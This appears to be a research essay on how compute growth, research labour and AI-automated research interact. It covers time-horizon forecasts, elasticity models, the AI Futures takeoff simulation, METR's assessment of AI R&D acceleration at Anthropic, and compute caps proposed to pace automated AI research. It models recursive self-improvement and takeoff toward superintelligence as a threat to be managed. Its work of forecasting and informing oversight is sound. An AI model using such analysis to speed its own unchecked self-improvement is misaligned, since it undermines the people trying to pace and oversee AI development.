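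If compute growth slows, AI with a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80 per cent reliability arrives seven years late, while a one-week horizon at 50 per cent is only two years late. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Going from a week to a month at 50 per cent reliability takes a little over a year on the old trend and two years longer after the slowdown, so progress then runs at just over a third of its old pace.

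The flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models could make the delays longer. In the paper, letting γ decline with scale improved the fit slightly and delayed the one-week milestone by seven years instead of two. The delay grows because, with diminishing returns, more of the compute needed for a milestone has yet to be added when growth slows.

OpenAI's plans have since changed. In February 2026 it told investors that its compute costs could approach $600 billion by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. OODA Loop (2026) reported a later forecast of about $750 billion through 2030, after new agreements with cloud companies. These totals may not cover the same costs as the paper's forecast.

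A larger total budget doesn't necessarily mean faster growth in compute, which is what matters in this model. Suppose the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030, starts with the $50 billion budgeted for 2026 and grows by the same factor each year. Spending then has to grow 1.57-fold a year. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, compute grows about 2.3-fold a year. With $600 billion, it grows 2.2-fold. Even with the larger budget, the time horizon grows only about 60 per cent as fast as it would if compute grew 4-fold a year, provided that R&D keeps its share of the compute.

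### Improvements that need scale

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, slower compute growth holds back software because researchers can run fewer experiments. It could also hold software back if some improvements help only in large training runs. The forecasts in the table would then be wrong, because they assume that a better algorithm multiplies the value of small and large runs by the same factor.

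The statistical evidence once favoured that assumption. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted equations to the results of past models and estimated that better algorithms had a negligible effect on how steeply performance improves with scale.

Later experiments support the opposite view. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the innovations of the past decade. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most later refinements to the transformer each gave less than a twofold gain, and together they barely changed how performance improved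 with scale.

Extrapolated to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, these results imply a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounts for another 3.7. Both gains are larger in larger runs, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total, counted in doublings. All other improvements contribute a factor of about 2.6. The earlier statistical study estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

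The experiments isolate cause and effect better than a fit to historical models can. But the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so estimates for 2023 require extrapolating over several orders of magnitude, which turns small errors in the slope into large ones. Even so, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25 per cent. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since. Better training data, which it didn't test, could explain some of the missing factor.

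The study supports Whitfill and colleagues' conclusion but contradicts their premise that ability depends only on *A* × *C*. That premise fails if an algorithm's value depends on the size of the training run. The Llama and Qwen test couldn't have detected this dependence, because both families are modern transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found that old and new transformers improve with scale at nearly the same rate.

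Scale also affects how much software progress a forecaster measures. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, increasingly large transformers with one later refinement gain about 63 per cent a year in efficiency over an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each size. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage. Part of the software progress measured in past data may therefore be a result of compute growth. That part would stop if training runs stopped growing, however many experiments researchers ran.

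The same issue affects estimates of how much progress is possible without more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main analysis that better algorithms add the same amount of capability at every compute budget, but notes that the gain might grow with the budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then raise AI ability only as far as the available compute allowed, and the rest of the gain would require more chips. The paper calls the evidence against a uniform gain across compute budgets conclusive, but Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments would not justify that confidence on their own.

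### Rising together without a tight link

Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same period will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. While compute and time horizons rose, AI companies also hired more researchers, gathered better data and learned to train models to reason. Compute may have been only one of several causes, in which case ability could keep growing fairly quickly even if compute growth slowed. Whitfill has raised a related problem with estimates of software progress, which is that more efficient models also tend to be larger. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this might reduce the estimated gains by about a factor of ten.

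Measured ability can follow progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, only loosely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published scores for how well its models predict text after pretraining alone, with lower scores being better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the score fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, it would have fallen by about 0.05 between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, compared with a fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Over the same period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's estimates of the time horizon rose about 60-fold.

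Most of that gain probably came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues count such improvements as software, so this doesn't refute their theory. It does make the theory harder to test, because the theory assumes that those improvements depended on experiment compute.

Since February 2026, OpenAI's score has been falling about seven times as fast as before. The company credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in part to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But OpenAI's spending on compute tripled in 2026, which is far too little to explain a sevenfold acceleration by itself.

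Anthropic is a clearer counterexample to strict proportionality. METR found in the company's internal data that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI's own contribution to research explains about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

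Progress can therefore speed up without faster growth in training compute. It doesn't follow that progress would continue if compute growth slowed, because Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly throughout. Researchers who get more help from AI may make better use of each experiment and still run out of ideas they can test. The most direct test would be a long slowdown in compute growth at a leading developer, which hasn't happened. Until it does, the middle rows of the table are more credible than either extreme, because software progress almost certainly depends on compute to some degree but doesn't appear to depend on compute alone.

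### METR's latest measurements

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend in the paper. METR (2026) re-estimated them in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year.

If the horizon always grew in proportion to compute, cutting its doubling time from 196 to 89 days would require compute to double 2.2 times as often, so growth of 4 times a year would have to become 21 times a year. Even Anthropic's total compute grew only 5.7-fold in 2025. Compute for reinforcement learning may have grown much faster for a while because it started from a low base, but that growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes a large share of total compute.

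Part of the acceleration may come from the measure itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates of the horizon for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, were around 6 minutes, so the trend since 2024 starts in the range where gains are easier. The models in the Llama and Qwen test also date from 2024, so their slope may not hold for tasks that take weeks.

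More recent gains lie outside that stretch, but they are hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Doubling every 196 days would have given about 6 hours by February 2026, and doubling every 89 days about 12. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fits the faster trend, but its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so it is also consistent with the slower one.

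METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person 8 hours or more, and METR has timed people on just 5 of those. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that abilities that matter for AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

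The 12-hour horizon of February 2026 is just under four doublings short of one month. AI would reach a one-month horizon around January 2027 at the faster rate or in early 2028 at the slower one. Whitfill and colleagues project 2029 without a slowdown and 2033 with one. If either of the newer dates is right, AI will reach a one-month horizon before or just as compute growth slows in their scenario, and most of the projected four-year delay will disappear. Milestones for longer tasks and higher reliability would still fall in the slow period.

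## Whether AI research can speed up without more chips

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of slower progress depends on an equation that includes chips for experiments but not researchers. Forecasters who expect explosive growth think researchers matter a great deal. They argue that once AI systems can do research, better software will let the same chips run more AI researchers, who will improve the software again. Progress could then keep accelerating without new hardware, in what is called a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips. The dispute is mostly about the extent to which additional research labour, human or AI, can compensate for a fixed supply of computation.

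### Labour and compute in one equation

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. For AI research, the inputs are labour, *L*, and experiment compute, *K*:

**research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, limited compute caps research effort, however many researchers are added. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and effort keeps rising with labour, but more and more slowly.

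Suppose research labour and experiment compute start at 1 each and have equal weight, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0.87 | 6.7× | 88× |
| 1 | 10× | none |
| 2.58 | 35× | none |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5× | none |

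The same number of AI researchers can therefore produce a fiftyfold speed-up or none, depending on the σ a forecaster chooses. But over a few years it matters less whether σ is just above or just below 1. At σ = 0.87 the speed-up has a ceiling, but even a hundredfold increase in labour leaves the speed-up far below it.

The example is too favourable to AI researchers because they also run on chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, they compete with experiments for compute until better software reduces the compute they need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats the compute for running AI researchers and the compute for experiments as separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, training compute and data.

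AI may also be unable to do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software progress that makes AI researchers cheaper to run from progress that lets them take over tasks only humans could do. If no research task can be skipped, a company with millions of cheap AI programmers still has to wait for humans to do the tasks AI can't. The paper's model deliberately excludes shortages of training and experiment compute, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion hold only if chips don't run short first.

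### When the feedback sustains itself

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the production function into an equation for software progress. In the notation used above for the slowdown forecast, it is:

**growth rate of A = constant × (research effort)^λ / A^β**

Here *A* is software efficiency, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of copies the same chips can run, so research labour grows with software efficiency. They hold everything else fixed, including the chips.

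If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows as fast as *A*, and progress accelerates as long as λ is larger than β. If λ and β differ by 0.1, each doubling takes only about 7 per cent less or more time than the one before, but these changes compound. If σ is exactly 1, labour has only part of the weight, and the condition becomes (1 − γ)λ > β, which is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, effort levels off, so progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative. Ideas would then get easier to find as software improved, and a fixed team of human researchers would set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

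An elasticity above 1 isn't enough on its own, because λ/β must also reach 1. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier research that found it possible for λ to exceed β but called the evidence imperfect and mixed. The slowdown forecast's figure of 0.95 for OpenAI is an estimate of λ/β and falls just short, but the forecast applies it to experiment compute, not labour.

These conditions are also mathematical tests for an explosion, meaning growth without limit. With an elasticity of 0.87, research would fail the test but could still speed up twentyfold before the effect faded. A simulation covering five years would therefore still show very fast progress.

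### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought. If companies use far more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, the two must be good substitutes. Their data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute and got a σ of 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher when the relative price of compute halves.

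Their other estimate counts experiments instead of FLOP, because an idea for a frontier model may need a test near the frontier's scale, and such tests get bigger as the models do. Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

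The two results differ because computation became cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is priced per unit of computation, they were shifting money towards an input as it got cheaper, as buyers do with good substitutes. Priced per near-frontier experiment, compute took a growing share of their budgets even as it became more expensive, presumably because companies couldn't do without it.

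The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Companies don't publish yearly figures for their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They based this on the press report of OpenAI's 2024 spending, which probably understated research. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

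The assumption of a constant third is most damaging to the second estimate. It keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which leaves little variation for relative prices to explain. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. That would be a good argument for the second version if research compute were measured independently.

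Forecasters have mostly chosen elasticities near 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which has an elasticity of 1 and turns a hundredfold increase in labour alone into a 12.6-fold increase in progress. The AI Futures Project's simulation uses 0.87. These values are judgements, but they are more plausible than either estimate, because researchers clearly can economise on compute but can't do without it.

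### Getting more from each experiment

The main reply to the compute objection is that better researchers need fewer chips. They can choose experiments more carefully, drop bad ideas before testing them and learn more from small runs. Whitfill and Wu include learning from small runs in their second version as a multiplier. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's scale is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many. They keep this multiplier constant, which assumes AI will be no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. If AI could learn as much from tests a tenth as large, a company could run ten times as many on the same chips.

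This reply is weaker if important improvements only show their value in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, for example, so a small test would have understated it. Researchers could still run tests at several small scales and extrapolate the trend, but that becomes risky when frontier runs are many orders of magnitude larger.

Companies can also change which research they pursue. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects a company with huge amounts of AI labour to favour research that needs more thought and less compute. This would make the effective elasticity higher than any measured at companies where researchers were scarce. METR researcher Thomas Kwa raised a similar doubt about formulas fitted to human research teams, because a superhuman researcher might find ways to run each experiment on less compute.

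Tom Davidson, who built the full takeoff model, splits the question into three parts in *Updates from METR report* (2026): how much more AI research labour a gain in capability provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much that effort then raises capability. The objection that research is limited by compute concerns the second part. If extra labour adds little to total effort, AI could take over research soon without setting off an intelligence explosion. A forecaster can therefore shorten the time to full automation without expecting a faster takeoff afterwards.

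### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting models behind *AI 2027* with a simulation that includes both labour and experiment compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* sets out its main milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
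- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence is further ahead of the best humans than they are of the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

At each step, the simulation allocates fixed percentages of the leading company's compute to training, experiments and automated coders. It calculates how many experiments the company runs from the coders and the experiment compute. Multiplying that number by the researchers' skill at choosing experiments gives research effort, which improves software efficiency with diminishing returns. Better software efficiency raises effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and research.

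Because the percentages are fixed, experiment compute grows at the same rate as the company's total. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, by contrast, a large share of the company's compute moved to experiments once AI took over research. Kwa asked why the simulation didn't choose the best split at each moment. Brendan Halstead, one of the simulation's developers, replied that it isn't obvious what "best" means. A company that wanted only to maximize its effective compute at the end of the year would put all its compute into experiments until a certain day, then switch it all to training.

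### When compute growth slows

The AI Futures Project expects limits on chip production, investment and energy to slow the growth of compute, and it projects slower growth for the leading company than *AI 2027* did. With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model predicts it in December 2031, about five years later. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the difference, and including experiment compute as an input accounts for about another. A smaller boost from AI before it fully automates coding accounts for two years, and other changes in the settings account for the remaining year.

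Slower compute growth also lengthens takeoff. Kwa found that when he made longer coding tasks harder for AI to master, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than 4, although that setting is only supposed to affect the first milestone. Halstead suspected that takeoff was slower because it began later, when compute was growing more slowly. He tested this by delaying the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040 in two ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. A flatter automation curve may explain part of the effect, but Halstead thought compute growth was probably the larger cause.

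### What coders can do alone

In this model, automated coders speed up research only until the company runs short of compute for their experiments. The modellers' 90 per cent range is that unlimited coding labour would make research between 2 and 201 times as fast. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 20.

The model also assumes that coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so having a hundred times as many coders helps only as much as having the original number working ten times as fast. With the default elasticity and a ceiling of 20, that tenfold gain multiplies the number of experiments the company completes by only 2.1. The factor is 1.2 with a ceiling of 2 and 3.3 with a ceiling of 201.

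The same settings imply that losing compute slows research much less than proportionally. The model gives experiment compute diminishing returns, so a tenth of the compute contributes 22 per cent as much. Coders make up for some of the loss, so research continues at about 38 per cent of its previous speed, a slowdown by a factor of 2.7. Across the range of ceilings, the factor runs from about 2 to 4. According to Kwa's summary of the project's sensitivity tests, this slowdown is uncertain enough that the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence could exceed six and a half years.

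### Research taste

Progress in the model can still accelerate on fixed chips through research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The December version assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so the ceiling on coding doesn't apply to it. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and better taste leads to better software, which raises effective compute further.

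The modellers call the extreme case a taste-only singularity. After AI has fully automated research, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, without extra coders or chips. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, taste improves too slowly, and each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. But doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations, and in 17 per cent of simulations they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

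If the first doubling takes six months, research becomes 32 times as fast after about 45 months in the median case and after 17 months at the *AI 2027* rate. In the full simulation, growing compute and better coding shorten both times.

Much of this rests on guesses about minds that don't exist yet. The project asked 12 people how much taste varies among human researchers, and their answers roughly fit the model's exponential curve. No such survey can test the curve beyond the best human. Kwa noted that the curve implies about 50 times the median researcher's taste at nine standard deviations above the median, and said he had no idea whether that was right. The model caps taste, but the cap has little effect within the human range.

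An earlier model by Davidson and Houlden leaves out research taste and estimates the strength of the feedback from how quickly AI systems have become more efficient at a given level of performance. Efficiency is easier to measure than taste, but improving it mainly provides more AI researchers, and when experiment compute is fixed, their number helps less than their judgement does. Taste is therefore more relevant to this dispute, even though the evidence for its growth is worse.

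### How fast takeoff is

In some simulations takeoff lasts a few months, while in others the feedback weakens and AI reaches superintelligence only once more chips are available. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, AI went from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year in 26 per cent of runs and within three years in 43 per cent. The median run took about five years.

Lifland's overall forecast was faster, with a 30 per cent chance of takeoff within one year, a 60 per cent chance within three, and a median of about two years. He thought the model missed AI's contribution to designing and making chips, and the shift towards research that needs less compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median of about a year and a half. Both expect a faster takeoff than their model implies, partly because they think compute will hold research back less than it does in the model.

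### Revisions in 2026

In December, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was around the end of 2029 and Lifland's was in 2032. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, then corrected news stories about their forecasts and changed the website's default from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's. That switch alone would have made the dates shown on the website earlier in February than in December.

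Kwa also built a simpler version with eight parameters, published in February. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Their dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than they expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an AI with an 80 per cent time horizon of one year, rather than three, would be enough to automate coding, and none of these changes concerned compute.

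The forecasters revised the model again in the middle of the year and moved their dates slightly earlier still. They now rely mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers, because they had never agreed on the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would mean full automation. The gain would need to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60 per cent, a little below the 70 per cent the model gave with his settings.

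Two other changes affected takeoff. Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly AI acquires research taste and how much better the best researchers are than the median. The simulation began to account for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. The compute projections still dated from December, and Halstead said he had since become more optimistic about investment in AI.

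### Evidence from Anthropic

Until late 2026, arguments about AI speeding up its own development relied mostly on surveys and guesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders had never seen. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

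METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores described above. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

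The doubling surprised even people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The benchmark measure could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. On the other hand, AI's contribution could grow quickly as it takes over more of the research. Staff told METR that most of the benefit so far comes from AI assisting people rather than working on its own.

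### Was it AI or more compute?

METR's estimate that AI explains about 80 per cent of the acceleration may include a contribution from extra compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Counting the extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

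In Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, the pace of progress doubles if AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match. Labour contributes 55 per cent of that gain and compute 45 per cent. Applying the same split to METR's 80 per cent would attribute 44 per cent to AI. With no extra compute, labour would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress.

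Anthropic's accounts give Tadepalli's premise some support, because training, research and internal use took a rising share of a fast-growing compute bill. But compute was also growing before the acceleration, and only an increase in its growth rate could explain faster progress. Published figures don't show how much compute went to experiments in each period.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much. Even if every researcher worked 12 times as fast, AI progress would be only 3.9 times as fast with the same compute, according to Greenblatt's formula.

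Kwa derived a lower figure from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that coding agents alone had probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive, but that research overall had sped up less because it also needs compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour while compute stays fixed speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46. The gap between Kwa's figure and METR's doubling could come from more experiment compute or from help with research that isn't coding.

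### Compute limits at a company that keeps buying chips

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in.

Even if the finding is right, it is weak evidence about progress on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's compute has been growing rapidly, and a company can avoid a shortage of experiment compute for years by buying more, whatever the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The acceleration counts against the strictest form of the compute objection, in which researchers were already so short of experiments that making them more productive would achieve nothing. But it can't be used to tell whether the elasticity is 0.87 or 2, because labour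 and compute both rose.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra also judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expected rather than observed progress.

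Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate research sooner than he had thought, but only as moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. That seems right. The measured doubling shows that AI labour is already valuable to a company with plenty of new chips, but it doesn't establish that the gains would compound. An explosion on fixed chips requires AI labour to stay valuable after it has grown a hundredfold and compute hasn't grown at all.

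### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Much of that evidence could plausibly be explained in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for simulations.

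ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are credible. The company also had a less flattering incentive, since it was about to sell shares to the public, and METR found that Anthropic's published risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

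A few numbers would help more than the full report. If Anthropic published its experiment compute, research staff and rate of software progress for each quarter, outsiders could see whether that rate had risen faster than experiment compute. They could also repeat Whitfill and Wu's estimate for one company without assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute. These figures wouldn't show what happens when compute stops growing, but they would narrow the range of estimates for how easily research labour can replace compute, which now runs from no substitution to an elasticity above 2.

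## What simulations say about limiting compute for AI research

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, counted more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies who asked the US government in July 2026 to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Pacing means slowing AI research on purpose while people go on using AI. Compute is the easiest research input to limit because auditors can count chips. Forecasters have since used their simulations to estimate how long various limits would delay AI progress, and their estimates range from a few days to about a year.

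### A tenfold cut

In the AI Futures Model, if an AI company loses nine-tenths of its R&D compute on the day it automates its own coding, the rest of takeoff takes about six times as long in the median case, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. After the cut, the company runs a tenth as many experiments and AI researchers, and trains new models a tenth as fast.

This compares two companies whose compute stays constant after that day, one with all its chips and one with a tenth of them. A takeoff that would last one year at the first company would last six years at the second. The slowdown would be greater when measured against a company that kept buying chips.

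The calculation needs a different definition of effective compute from the usual one. Davidson's model and GATE multiply all the training compute spent so far by today's software efficiency, which works badly after a sudden cut. If the modeller divides the accumulated compute by ten, the company's best model instantly loses ability, although the company still has the model. If the modeller leaves the accumulated compute alone, each new algorithm improves training runs that ended years ago, and the cut hardly seems to matter. The modified version values each FLOP at the software efficiency of the day on which the company spends it:

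**effective compute added per year = T × A**

Here *T* is training speed in FLOP per year and *A* is software efficiency. The rate of progress is the amount being added divided by the amount accumulated so far.

Cutting *T* tenfold therefore cuts the rate of progress tenfold at first. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it now grows by 26 per cent a year. Growth then recovers as software improves, because each new FLOP counts for more relative to the old total. The recovery ends when effective compute grows as fast as software efficiency.

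Software also improves more slowly than before, partly because the company runs fewer experiments. Call this direct slowdown *r*, and call the slowdown of takeoff as a whole *N*. A company that takes *N* times as long on a tenth of the chips puts *N*/10 as much training compute into each stretch of progress. Better software has to supply the missing factor of 10/*N*, which is about 1.7 if *N* is six. But software gets harder to improve as it gets better, at a rate set by the exponent β from the earlier equations, so:

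**N = r × (10 / N)^β**

Takeoff would slow only by a factor of *r* if ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), and by nearly the full factor of ten if they got harder extremely quickly, because software could then make up almost none of the missing compute. The table shows the equation's solutions at three illustrative values of β, using the 2.7-fold slowdown of research calculated earlier and both ends of its range.

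| Direct slowdown of research (*r*) | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4× | 5.3× | 6.7× |
| 2.7 | 4.2× | 5.9× | 7.2× |
| 4 | 5.4× | 6.9× | 8.0× |

Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold figure comes from the current rate of software progress. The figure also depends on how much experiment compute contributes to software progress, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. The timing of the cut matters less. If the cut came two years before AI automated coding, the median slowdown would be about fivefold.

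The calculation treats training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes have to restart from scratch, which takes far longer on a tenth of the chips, so a cut of that size would probably slow progress somewhat more than the calculation implies.

### A lower level or slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues studied a fall in the growth rate of compute, which has a very different effect over time from a one-off cut in its level.

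If a company's compute quadruples every year and keeps doing so after a tenfold cut, it returns to its old level in 20 months. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, the time horizon eventually grows as fast as before the cut but stays 20 months behind schedule. If compute growth instead slows from quadrupling to doubling each year, the company has half its planned compute after one year, a tenth after 3.3 years and a thirty-second after five. The delay keeps growing as long as compute growth stays low.

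A tenfold cut is therefore the stronger measure for about three years, after which halving growth is stronger. Most proposals for pacing limit the share of compute that goes to research, which lowers the amount of research compute but does not change its growth rate.

### Caps and minimum shares

Dean and Larsen propose that companies limit capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable, to a fixed share of their compute. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The chips would keep running, but more of them would serve customers or do safety research. In their illustration of a milder limit, which leaves about 20 per cent of compute for capabilities research, the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

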